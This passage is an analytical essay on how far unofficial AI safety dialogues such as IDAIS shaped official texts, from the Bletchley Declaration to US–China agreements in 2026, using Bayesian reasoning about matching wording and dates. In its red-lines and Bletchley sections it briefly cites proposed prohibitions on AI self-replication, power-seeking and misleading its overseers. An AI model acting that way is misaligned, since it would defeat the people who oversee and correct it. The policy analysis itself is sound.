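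A researcher can allow for a shared source by measuring what experts thought before the dialogue and comparing ideas that were equally common among them at that point. This removes the effect of the shared source but not any effect of the dialogue. The comparison goes wrong if the researcher measures expert opinion afterwards, because the dialogue may have changed it.

Suppose that adoption by a dialogue raises an idea's chance of becoming current among experts from 0.2 to 0.6. Officials never read the dialogue's statement and learn about ideas only from experts. As before, an idea has a 0.5 chance of reaching an official text if it is current among experts and a 0.05 chance if it isn't. Adoption by the dialogue then more than doubles an idea's overall chance of reaching an official text, from 14% to 32%. Yet among ideas that are current after the dialogue, half reach official texts whether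 or not the dialogue adopted them. A researcher who held expert opinion after the dialogue fixed would therefore conclude that the dialogue had no effect.

In this example D affects C, which affects P, whereas in the original fork C affects both D and P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a chain and a fork imply the same pattern of correlation and independence, so statistics on the three variables alone can't distinguish them. Dates can help, but less so for a series of meetings. By the time the scientists met in London, four earlier dialogues, in Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, could already have changed what experts thought. Controlling for expert opinion as of March 2026 would isolate the effect of the London meeting but hide anything the earlier dialogues had contributed.

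Measuring opinion only after a dialogue can also make it look as if the dialogue hurt the chances of the ideas it promoted. An idea may become widespread because the dialogue promoted it or because an alarming event brought it to mind, and the event may also have moved governments directly. Among ideas that are widespread afterwards, those the dialogue ignored are more likely to have had such an event behind them, so governments will adopt them more often than the ideas the dialogue promoted.

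Sceptics who credit a common background can make the same kind of mistake as enthusiasts. In another simulation by Shalizi and Thomas, people began with choices made by coin toss and then copied randomly chosen neighbours, who tended to resemble them in a fixed trait. After 3,000 rounds, the trait visibly predicted people's choices, although it had no effect on them. Similarly, a critic might attribute AI safety experts' shared support for an idea to their shared values, when the experts may have copied it from each other, some of them perhaps at a dialogue.

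### What organisers hope to add

In their handbook for organisers, Guest and colleagues considered two effects of dialogues especially promising. A dialogue could increase concern and understanding among the people who make decisions about AI, or be a "stepping stone" to closer cooperation between countries. Neither effect depends on inventing policies. Guest and colleagues explicitly connect the idea to epistemic communities, which they think helped with nuclear arms control.

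To strengthen the community itself, they suggest shared meals and excursions to build trust, smaller working groups when the main group is stuck, and glossaries to keep English and Chinese speakers from misunderstanding each other. These would affect policy, if at all, through what participants did later. None requires a new idea, and most would not show up in a published statement.

The handbook also gives an example of how a dialogue could improve on a widely shared idea. In a survey of 51 experts, 98% agreed with each of five safety measures for leading AI laboratories, including risk assessments before release and audits by outsiders. A dialogue that endorsed these measures could hardly be credited with originating them. But the survey seems to have covered only Western experts, and it described the measures in abstract terms, which may have made agreement easier. Guest and colleagues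 suggested that a dialogue could find out whether Chinese experts also agreed, and could make the measures more concrete.

If a dialogue did this well, its influence would appear in the details of an official text, such as who carries out an audit and when. Someone who recorded only whether the text mentioned audits would miss that influence.

The handbook recommends inviting people who are well connected to the groups that a dialogue should influence. This is sensible because they can pass the conclusions on to those groups, but it makes evaluation harder because they also have other ways of reaching the same officials. The better an organiser follows the advice, the more official texts will match the dialogue's statements, even if the meeting itself changes nothing.

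### When several routes lead to the same policy

Suppose a dialogue conveys an idea to officials with probability 0.6, and other routes, such as advisers and published reports, together convey it with probability 0.9. The dialogue and the other routes work independently, and officials adopt the idea if it reaches them at all. The probability that it doesn't reach them is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so they adopt it 96% of the time, compared with 90% without the dialogue.

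An idea can reach officials by several routes, any one of which would have been enough to get it into an official text. This is called overdetermination. For example, out of 100 ideas in official texts, a dialogue might convey 60, of which 54 also reach officials by another route. A participant could truthfully say that officials heard about all 60 at the dialogue, but without it the text would have been different in only six cases.

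The result depends heavily on how likely the other routes are to convey the idea. If they do so with probability *q*, removing a dialogue that conveys it with probability *d* lowers the probability of adoption by *d*(1 − *q*). With *d* = 0.6, the drop is 6 percentage points if *q* = 0.9, but 48 points, from 68% to 20%, if *q* = 0.2. The same dialogue could therefore matter a great deal in a country whose officials have few contacts with AI safety experts and hardly at all in Britain, which provides part of the International AI Safety Report's secretariat.

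A dialogue can be valuable even if removing it would change little. The 90% chance that officials hear of the idea without the dialogue may itself combine a scientific report, a few advisers and a summit. Removing any one of those might also change little, yet without any of them the officials would not have heard of the idea. The dialogue also reduces the risk that officials miss the idea from 10% to 4%, and organisers who believe the idea could prevent a catastrophe may reasonably think that this is worth a meeting. If the dialogue reaches officials first, they may also act months earlier, so it can influence the timing of a policy that would have come anyway.

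The routes probably aren't independent, so the calculation could overstate or understate the dialogue's effect. If the dialogue only reaches officials who have already heard the idea, removing it changes nothing. If it reaches all the officials whom the other routes miss, removing it lowers adoption from 100% to 90%. An organiser who wants to make a difference should therefore look for officials who don't already know the people on the guest list.

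## What can matching words and dates show?

Matching words are good evidence that officials borrowed from a dialogue only if the officials would have been unlikely to write those words otherwise. Most phrases in AI policy are weak evidence because they appear in dozens of earlier documents, but a few unusual details are good evidence. Dates can rule out influence more easily than they can establish it.

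### How much a match is worth

Bayes' rule puts a number on the value of a match. A researcher starts with the odds that the drafters of an official text borrowed from a dialogue statement. She then multiplies those odds by how much likelier the match is if they borrowed than if they didn't:

odds after = odds before × Pr(match | borrowed) / Pr(match | not borrowed)

Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, that the drafters borrowed from the statement, and then finds a widely used phrase in both texts. Drafters who borrowed would use the phrase with probability 0.9, and drafters who had never seen the statement would use it with probability 0.6. The phrase is therefore 1.5 times as likely if they borrowed, which raises the odds to 1.5 to 4 and the probability to 27%.

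Now suppose she finds an odd detail instead. The probability that a borrower would keep it is 0.5, and the probability that another drafter would come up with it is 0.02. The ratio is 25, the odds become 25 to 4, and the probability of borrowing rises to 86%. Borrowers are less likely to keep the odd detail than the common phrase, but it is much better evidence because other drafters would rarely write it. A detail like this is a *diagnostic feature*.

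These numbers are invented, but a researcher can estimate the most important one, the chance of a match without borrowing. She can check how often the feature appears in texts written before the dialogue, or by people who couldn't have known about it.

If the unusual detail is missing from the official text, the probability of borrowing falls from 20% to 11%, because the detail would be missing 50% of the time with borrowing and 98% of the time without it.

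Several weak matches can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Three common phrases, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would then raise the probability of influence from 20% to 46%. However, people who write about AI risk tend to mention cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control together, so a drafter who includes one will probably include the others, and matching all three is little more evidence of influence than matching one.

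A diagnostic feature may also fit more than one source. For example, the one-third spending figure fits both the Ditchley statement and the scientists' paper in *Science*. If a researcher were 86% sure that an official got the figure from one of the two, and both were equally likely, the probability that it came from the Ditchley statement would be only 43%.

Scholars who study ancient manuscripts have a similar rule, that shared errors are better evidence of a link between two texts than shared correct wording. Two scribes may both have the correct word because each copied a good text. If both have the same strange mistake, one probably copied from the other, or both copied from a lost manuscript that contained it. The exceptions are mistakes that scribes easily make on their own, such as skipping a line. In policy documents, the shared mistake might be an outdated figure, a clumsy translation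 or a legal error.

### Tracing copied text in laws

Political scientists have automated the search for borrowed passages. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (2015), John Wilkerson, David Smith and Nicholas Stramp compared the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform, with other bills from the same Congress. They used an algorithm that biologists developed to compare molecular sequences. It adds points for matching words and subtracts them for mismatches and gaps, so it can find a shared passage even after someone has edited it.

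The researchers found that ideas in the Act had also appeared in bills that never became law. Anyone who judged those bills by whether they passed would have missed this. They also had to separate policy content from boilerplate, the standard legal language that appears in bills on every subject.

In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* (2015), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Konstantin Kashin started from a known source, the model bills of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that brings together companies and mostly conservative state legislators. They searched state bills for language from these models and found extensive copying. Legislators with less time and staff for writing their own bills relied on the models more.

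Given that second finding, copied text may not be good evidence that a group caused a policy to be adopted. A legislator who already wanted the policy may copy a model bill to save work. In that case, the group that wrote it influenced the wording, and perhaps the details, but the state might have adopted much the same policy anyway.

Text matching works poorly on diplomatic texts. A bill can run to hundreds of pages, but a summit declaration or dialogue statement is only a few pages long, so there is much less text to match. Diplomats also renegotiate sentences until every country can accept them, which removes the distinctive wording that an algorithm would look for. Much of what remains is boilerplate, such as the wish for AI to be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". Translation between English and Chinese can also erase a match in wording.

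Text matching works better on successive drafts of one document than on separate documents. A draft of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration contained a 22-word sentence about catastrophic harm, and the final version differs from it by two words, so any text-alignment program would match them. The Ditchley statement and the Declaration have no sentences in common.

### When a language model helps with the draft

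Officials who use AI to write may now produce similar phrases without reading each other's work or sharing advisers. Two people who ask the same chatbot for a paragraph on AI risk are likely to get similar paragraphs.

AI-assisted writing was already common two years ago. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had generated or modified nearly 14% of the text in United Nations press releases by late 2024, and up to 24% in corporate press releases. They based these estimates on the frequency of words that language models use unusually often. This method works for large collections of documents but can't identify who wrote a particular sentence. Press releases are also easier to write with a chatbot than a declaration that diplomats negotiate word by word, so the rate for official agreements may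 be quite different.

AI drafting mostly weakens evidence from style and stock phrases, but it could also weaken evidence from odd details. Suppose chatbots suggest a detail so often that drafters who never saw the dialogue statement include it with probability 0.1 instead of 0.02. The same match would then raise the probability of borrowing from 20% to 56%, instead of to 86%.

A chatbot may suggest the detail because its training data included the dialogue statement. The dialogue would then meet the test for influence, because the official text would have been different without it, even though nobody in the ministry had heard of the meeting. This would be extremely hard to prove.

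### Where "red lines" came from

The phrase "red lines" is the most likely sign of IDAIS's influence on the wording of policy, because the Beijing statement of March 2024 made it well known among people who work on AI safety. But the phrase was in use long before then.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which published ethical guidelines in April 2019. In a newspaper article that month, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he complained that the group had dropped the phrase "red lines" from the guidelines. His own list of prohibitions had included lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring by governments, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. In January 2021, the campaign group European Digital Rights and dozens of other organisations asked the Commission for red lines in its planned AI law, mainly against uses such as mass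 surveillance. In April 2021, two and a half years before the first IDAIS meeting, the Commission proposed a law that would ban several uses of AI.

The phrase "red line" is even less distinctive in Chinese. Officials have long used *hongxian* for other limits, such as the minimum area of farmland and the boundaries of protected land. The Chinese version of the Ditchley statement uses the same word.

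IDAIS used the phrase "red lines" before the Beijing meeting. The Ditchley signatories recommended "clear red lines that, if crossed, mandate immediate termination" of an AI system, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but they did not list any. The Beijing meeting added a list of five. A researcher should therefore look for the details of that list and give little weight to the phrase.

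#### From Beijing to the Global Call

In March 2025, nine members of a World Economic Forum council published *AI red lines*, which lists nine possible red lines. The article mentions that a similar concept had appeared in the Beijing statement. Stuart Russell, who helped convene IDAIS and signed that statement, is the first contributor listed.

On 22 September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and Russell's centre at Berkeley (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). The campaign's website cites the Beijing statement as a precedent.

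An article on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), then promoted the campaign and cited IDAIS as evidence of a growing consensus. In December, The Future Society held a session on red lines in London as part of its Athens Roundtable, with 76 experts from 16 countries. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* states that the Global Call directly informed the session.

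The table shows whether and how the five Beijing prohibitions appear in three of these texts. The middle column uses the examples now on the campaign's website. The organisers offer these as illustrations and do not endorse any particular red line.

| Beijing prohibition | World Economic Forum article | Global Call | London session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without approval | Copying only | Yes | Yes, mainly self-improvement |
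| Unduly increasing its own power | No | No | Partly, through limits on access to money and computing |
| Helping to design weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carrying out serious cyberattacks autonomously | Yes, as breaking into computers | Yes | Yes, as an unacceptable risk |
| Misleading designers or regulators about the other lines | No | No | Partly, as a risk of deception |

Weapons and cyberattacks appear in all three, but they are also in nearly every document about AI risk. The two prohibitions most typical of the AI safety community, on seeking power and misleading overseers, matched least well. The World Economic Forum authors and the Global Call also added concerns from the AI ethics tradition, such as surveillance and AI that pretends to be human.

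Shared wording is better evidence of borrowing than shared topics. In the text from IDAIS, the Beijing statement forbids AI to help design weapons of mass destruction "or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention". On its website, the Global Call for AI Red Lines would prohibit systems that facilitate such weapons "or that violate the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions". The conventions bind states, so an AI system can't strictly violate them, and a lawyer drafting independently would probably have put it differently. Manuscript scholars look for shared slips of this kind as signs of copying. The campaign credits the IDAIS scientists only for its line on self-replication, but its organisers probably took the line on weapons from them as well.

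The OECD article contains another clear trace. As an example of a red line that is too vague, it asks how anyone could test whether a system is "unduly increasing its power and influence", which is almost exactly the Beijing wording. It suggests a definition based on whether an action leaves the system with a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. IDAIS therefore influenced the article partly by providing wording to improve on.

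#### A chain of related authors

These citations and borrowed words show that the Beijing statement influenced later advocacy. They are much weaker evidence of influence on governments, because many of the same people were involved at each stage.

At least 11 of the 24 Beijing signatories later signed the Global Call. The campaign's website displays ten of their names, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI also signed. The organisations that endorsed the Call include FAR.AI and the Beijing Academy of AI. IDAIS's lists show that the academy's chairman and director had both signed in Beijing. Russell's name appears on the Beijing statement, the World Economic Forum article and the Global Call, but he is one person with a consistent opinion and should count as one source.

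The names of the host organisations can also mislead. The World Economic Forum and OECD articles both carry notices that the views are the authors' own, and neither is an official text. A careless writer could easily present them as evidence that the Forum and the OECD had adopted the scientists' proposal.

The campaign makes a stronger claim about its workshops. After six of them in five countries, its organisers reported that the same six areas of risk had "surfaced independently" every time. The Future Society, which had helped to launch the Call, ran one of the six in London and used it to build on the campaign. Participants could name any risk they thought nobody should be allowed to create, so their agreement is some evidence for the claim. But people who accept a campaign's invitation to discuss red lines have probably read its website. Participants also named areas outside the six,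 including AI control of critical infrastructure and the use of AI in courts.

The Call reached far beyond IDAIS. According to its press release, more than 200 prominent people signed it, including nine former heads of state or ministers. Several serving legislators also signed, including Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety legislation. If either later proposes a law containing a line from the Beijing list, the route from the dialogue to the law will be short and well documented. But it will run through a campaign with hundreds of other supporters, so a researcher would still have to ask whether the campaign would have used that line without the Beijing dialogue.

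The closest official match so far came in May 2024, ten weeks after the Beijing meeting. At a summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU committed to identifying risk thresholds that advanced AI should not cross without effective mitigation. Leading AI companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk would be "intolerable". The OECD article presents both as early forms of red lines.

The Seoul commitments match the Beijing statement poorly in the details. The Beijing signatories named the forbidden behaviour themselves and wanted an international audit to enforce the rules, while the companies in Seoul kept the right to set their own thresholds. A much closer model for the companies' promises is the policy based on dangerous capabilities that Anthropic published in September 2023, before IDAIS existed. The scientists may have made governments more willing to discuss limits, but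 nothing in the Seoul texts points specifically to Beijing as a source.

### Ditchley and Bletchley

The Ditchley statement came out the day before the Bletchley summit opened, but both groups had written their texts earlier. The order in which they wrote them considerably weakens the case that the scientists influenced the Declaration at the last minute.

The scientists met from 18 to 20 October, according to Tsinghua University's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). By then the British government had already sent summit attendees a draft declaration. Bloomberg saw the draft, and *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quotes it at length.

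| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September | Britain's deputy prime minister describes the summit's concerns at the UN |
| 25 September | The British government publishes an introduction to the summit |
| 16 October | Date on the draft declaration |
| 18–20 October | The scientists meet at Ditchley Park |
| 19 October | Bloomberg publishes extracts from the draft |
| 25 October | Officials' target date for the final wording |
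| 31 October | The organisers publish the Ditchley statement |
| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley Park and issue the Declaration |

The official draft contained the ideas the two texts share before the scientists arrived at Ditchley. It warned of catastrophic harm from deliberate misuse or loss of control, and gave developers of the most powerful systems a special responsibility for safety. An accompanying document proposed an international panel to write a yearly report on the science of AI safety, the plan that became the International AI Safety Report.

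Some of these ideas were older still. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023) appeared more than three weeks before the Ditchley meeting. A copy on the Berkeley centre's website, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), names misuse and loss of control as the summit's two main categories of risk. Since the Berkeley centre was a partner in the dialogue, the scientists could easily have known the government's plans when they wrote their statement. Bloomberg also published parts of the official draft while they were meeting. If one text influenced the other, the official draft had more opportunity to influence the scientists' statement than the reverse.

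Participants could still have influenced the final wording in private between 18 and 25 October, or later if officials missed their deadline. Comparing the draft with the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is a fair test of this, because it shows what officials changed after the dialogue began.

The edits made the text milder. In the passages that Milligan and Deutsch quote, the draft refers four times to "dangerous" capabilities. The final text never uses the word and refers instead to "harmful" or "significant" capabilities. The draft warned that AI systems may "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The Declaration replaces this with "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The scientists at Ditchley had warned that AI might escape human control altogether, so these edits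 moved the Declaration away from their position. The scientists may have prevented larger cuts, but nothing in the two versions suggests that they did.

The deleted clause also shows how similar wording can mislead. It is close to the Beijing prohibition on AI that unduly increases its own power and influence, which the scientists agreed on five months later. If British officials had first published the clause in the summer of 2024, it would have looked like a clear example of borrowing from IDAIS.

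One of the edits may have come from Ditchley, but officials did not need to get the idea there. The final text refers to "alignment with human intent", and the scientists had wanted systems "demonstrably aligned with their designer's intent". However, the government's own introduction had already described systems that "we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions".

A better candidate is the Declaration's promise to support an international network of scientific research on AI safety. The Ditchley signatories had asked for a global network of research and governance institutions. Bloomberg did not publish the whole draft, so this promise could have been a late addition. But the European Commission was already pressing for international collaboration on the subject, and a research network is an obvious thing for a scientific summit to endorse.

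The Declaration omits the scientists' more distinctive requests: mandatory registration of powerful models, red lines that trigger a shutdown and a figure for spending on safety. Fortune (2023), citing the Financial Times, reported that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures than the Declaration's. Fortune doesn't name the statement, but the description fits the one from Ditchley.

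The dialogue may have affected who signed the Declaration, even if it did not affect the text. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* quotes the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who was pleased that China had "ended up signing the same communique that everyone else did". Well-known Chinese scientists had just declared their concern in public, which could have made it easier for China to sign. The dates are consistent with this, but they are equally consistent with the Chinese government having decided before the Ditchley meeting.

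### A match that is too general

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office published the call as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact".

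Several features of Burnham's remarks could be read as signs of IDAIS influence. Human control is a theme of every IDAIS statement from Ditchley to Shanghai, the first of the Beijing red lines covers self-improvement, and "line in the sand" is close in meaning to "red line". Burnham also spoke a month before the Global Call's deadline for an international agreement.

But British ministers were making the same point before the scientists first met. In September 2023 the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN that the coming summit would address the risk of "losing control of the machines", according to LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023). A politician who warns about advanced AI will almost certainly mention human control, whatever he has read. If the probability that he mentions it is 0.95 when he has borrowed from IDAIS and 0.9 when he hasn't,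 the match raises a 20% chance of borrowing to 21%.

The warning about self-improvement is slightly more specific, but by late 2026 AI companies were openly discussing how much their models were helping to build the next ones, so Burnham's advisers could have learned about it from the news. Britain's turn to lead the G20 explains the timing at least as well as a campaign's deadline does.

The Compact's proposed subjects are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The Ditchley signatories had asked for incident tracking and independent audits, but so had many others. A clause that made a country's access to world markets depend on an international audit of its AI rules would be far better evidence of influence, because the Beijing signatories asked for that and few governments would propose it on their own.

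## Did unofficial talks produce the US–China steps on military and AI risk?

Unofficial talks probably helped the United States and China rebuild military contacts in 2023, and they may have helped bring China to a joint statement on nuclear weapons in 2024. There is much less reason to credit them with the alert line for AI incidents that the two governments agreed in September 2026.

The evidence in the first two cases is mostly testimony. An official who hears an idea at a private meeting can take it into formal talks without keeping any of its wording, so comparing texts would not reveal it. An NPR report of September 2026 includes statements from two people well placed to notice such influence: Sarah Beran, a White House official at the time of the military talks, and Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center until 2020.

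### Military channels, 2022–2023

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by cancelling talks between regional commanders, talks on defense policy, and meetings about safety at sea. Relations were still bad in February 2023, when the United States shot down a suspected Chinese surveillance balloon. Beijing declined a request from the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, to speak to his Chinese counterpart, according to *What’s the US–China AI ‘hotline’ that Trump plans to pitch to Xi Jinping?* (2026), an Al Jazeera explainer republished by the Dominican Republic Post. In November 2023 President Biden and President Xi met in California and agreed to restore the military contacts.

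Beran says that people floated ideas in Track II talks during this period, and that the ideas then went into the formal talks.

Beran's account is better evidence than a match between a dialogue statement and an official text, because she describes ideas moving from one meeting to another. If the texts matched only because both sets of talks had the same advisers, an official would be less likely to remember ideas moving that way. Beran also saw the process from the government's side, so she could compare outsiders' ideas with what her colleagues were already proposing.

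Officials can misremember where a suggestion came from. They hear the same one many times, and may remember the occasion when somebody put it well rather than the memo in which it first appeared.

It is also unclear how much difference the ideas made. The two countries had agreed on a secure link between their leaders in 1997, and had a military hotline from 2008 that gave each side 48 hours to respond. American officials complained that sometimes no one picked up. The difficulty in 2023 was getting Beijing to use existing channels, and unofficial talks could have helped with that. A retired Chinese officer might have explained which meeting would be easiest to restart, or what Washington should avoid saying in public while it was being arranged.

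Other factors also favoured restoring military contacts. The United States had sanctioned Li Shangfu in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons, and after he became defence minister, China would not let him meet Austin while the sanctions remained in force. China removed Li in October 2023, about three weeks before the two presidents met, which eliminated an obstacle that unofficial talks could not have. Both leaders also wanted their summit to succeed, and restoring military contacts was an obvious thing to announce. I suspect the unofficial talks affected how the channels were restored more than whether they were.

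Governments sometimes use unofficial meetings to try out proposals they aren't ready to endorse publicly. Suppose a Chinese professor suggested something at a Track II meeting that his foreign ministry had already approved. An American official might truthfully report that the idea came from Track II, even though it originated with the Chinese government. The dialogue would still have been influential if the ministry had no other comfortable way to raise the idea, but it would have conveyed a government proposal rather than expert advice.

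To confirm Beran's account, a historian would want the same kinds of records as for Pugwash: a participant's dated report to the White House or the State Department, and negotiating papers in which the idea first appears after that report. A Chinese participant's report to a ministry or the armed forces would show whether the idea reached Beijing the same way.

Under American law, the public can start requesting Biden's presidential records in January 2030, and he can keep some categories closed until 2037. China may never open its records. Until then, Beran could help most by naming one idea, the meeting where she believes it began, and the official who took it up. A second official could then confirm or dispute her account.

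### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's account, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is one sentence long and has no means of verification, but China had made no such public commitment before.

Shanahan says the statement was possible only because of years of Track II talks. This is a much stronger claim than Beran's, which is that the talks supplied ideas.

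The idea itself had a long official history in the United States, and Shanahan was part of it.

| Date | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Shanahan, as head of the Pentagon's AI centre | Nuclear command and control is the one area where he would pause before using AI |
| March 2021 | National Security Commission on AI, a body created by Congress | The United States should affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China |
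| July 2022 | United States, Britain and France, in a paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | They will keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review, the government's statement of its nuclear policy | The United States will keep a human "in the loop" for those actions |
| May 2024 | Paul Dean, a State Department official | Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia |
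| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |

The commission's recommendation is the most awkward of these for Shanahan, because an official American body had proposed asking China for this commitment more than three and a half years before Lima. Washington then adopted the policy, persuaded two allies to join it, and publicly invited China to do the same. These steps can explain the Lima statement without any unofficial dialogue.

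However, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a Track II dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019, well before the commission's final report. R. David Edelman, who appears in Brookings' July 2026 podcast episode *From Geneva*, had by then spent seven years in a dialogue on that subject. Some of the same arguments were probably circulating in both the dialogue and the commission. But few nuclear strategists anywhere want a machine to decide on a launch, so the two bodies could have reached that view separately.

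#### What the talks could have added

The American position was settled by 2022, so if the talks made a difference it was almost certainly on the Chinese side.

China had some reasons to hesitate. It reveals very little about how it commands its nuclear forces. It also prefers to promote its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, which the United States has not matched. Many Chinese experts suspect that American arms control proposals are meant to preserve an American lead. In July 2024, four months before Lima, China suspended official arms control talks, the government channel best suited to the subject, in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan.

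In those circumstances, a Chinese expert who had discussed the matter with Americans for five years might have been very helpful. He could have told his own officials that the commitment would not bring inspections, or that the Americans were asking for the same thing in private as in public. This is close to what Evangelista believes Soviet scientists did on missile defence after the Pugwash meetings.

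The wording of the Lima statement may offer a clue. In 2022 the three Western powers promised human control over actions that *inform* a decision to use nuclear weapons as well as those that carry it out. The Lima statement covers only the decision. On its face, it would let either country use AI to interpret radar signals or assess an attack, as long as a person gave the order. Somebody either narrowed the commitment or chose to begin with a narrower one. Shanahan's case would be much stronger if notes from a Track II meeting showed Chinese experts objecting to the broad version and accepting the narrow one, and American drafts changed soon afterwards.

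Without such notes, several simpler explanations could account for China's agreement. Senior officials still met despite the suspension of arms control talks. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, saw the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Beijing that August, and the two governments had held official talks on AI in Geneva in May. The promise also required China to give up little, since the Chinese Communist Party closely guards its control over the armed forces and is unlikely to have wanted to share it with an AI system. Biden was about to leave office, and a short statement was an easy way to end on good terms.

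China gave up little by making the promise, and either side of the argument can use that fact. It means that China needed little persuading, but also that it could have made the same promise in 2022, so its earlier silence needs explaining. Officials may have distrusted the request until people they knew vouched for it, or they may have been waiting for a summit at which the promise would be worth something.

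China's assent continued under President Trump. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent said this covers all major military operations, not only nuclear ones. Xinhua reported Xi's remarks more generally, as a wish to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

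The new agreement doesn't settle whether the Track II talks contributed to the 2024 commitment. If Chinese leaders were always comfortable with human control, the talks were less necessary than Shanahan thinks. But extending a commitment is easier than making it for the first time, and the talks may have helped bring about the original one.

### How much the witnesses could know

Shanahan could judge some parts of his claim better than others. He would know what people said in the meetings he attended, and he could form a reasonable opinion on whether the Chinese participants had changed their minds. But to know that nothing else would have produced the statement, he would need to know how Chinese leaders made the decision and what they would have done without the talks. He had left government four years earlier, and even a serving American official would have had to guess at both.

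This limit is common in testimony from dialogues, because participants who know the meeting well often know little about the government's decision. The officials who made the decision, in turn, may not know which of their advisers' ideas came from a meeting. Beran's testimony is valuable because she was close to both the dialogue and the decision, at least on the American side.

The sources' interests also affect how much weight their claims deserve. People who have given years to unofficial diplomacy would like to think it worked, and the organisations that run it need donors. Beran has less at stake. Officials usually prefer to credit their own colleagues, so it is mildly reassuring when one of them credits outsiders, although it is also a polite thing to say and does the official no harm.

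Bayes' rule can show how much it matters who credits a dialogue, using made-up numbers. Suppose there is initially a 20% chance that the dialogue contributed. An official has a 50% chance of describing ideas moving from the dialogue into formal talks if that happened, and a 10% chance if it didn't. Her statement would raise the 20% to 56%. A devoted participant has a 90% chance of crediting the dialogue if it contributed, and a 60% chance if it didn't. His statement would raise the 20% only to 27%. Praise is weak evidence when it comes from someone who would probably have offered it anyway.

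Everyone who attends these meetings has some interest in them, so a researcher who insisted on neutral witnesses would have none. It is more useful to judge witnesses by how specific they are. Both Americans are more specific than Ya-Qin Zhang, who named no policy that IDAIS had affected. Shanahan names a particular statement, which historians can investigate, and Beran describes a particular movement of ideas. A witness who volunteered a failure, such as an idea that the dialogue promoted for years and both governments ignored, would be more credible still.

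People who meet for years also come to share a story about what they achieved. Agreement with Shanahan from three American participants would therefore add less evidence than testimony from one Chinese official who had never attended but remembered reading a report of the meetings.

Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives a more modest account of what such talks do, and that modesty seems right to me. A dialogue can improve officials' understanding of the other side without being the reason for any particular agreement, and claiming only that it improved understanding requires far less knowledge of what would have happened without it. It is also possible that official requests and unofficial persuasion were each enough to secure the nuclear statement. In that case Shanahan would be right that the talks worked but wrong that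 nothing else could have.

### The incident line of September 2026

On 20 September 2026 Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. His stated reason was that the two leading AI powers should be more transparent with each other (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, and the talks did not cover American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

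It accepted within a week. Late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced an AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xinhua confirmed both in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

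So the immediate proposal came from the American government. Whether officials had taken the idea from unofficial talks is harder to say.

#### Who had suggested it before

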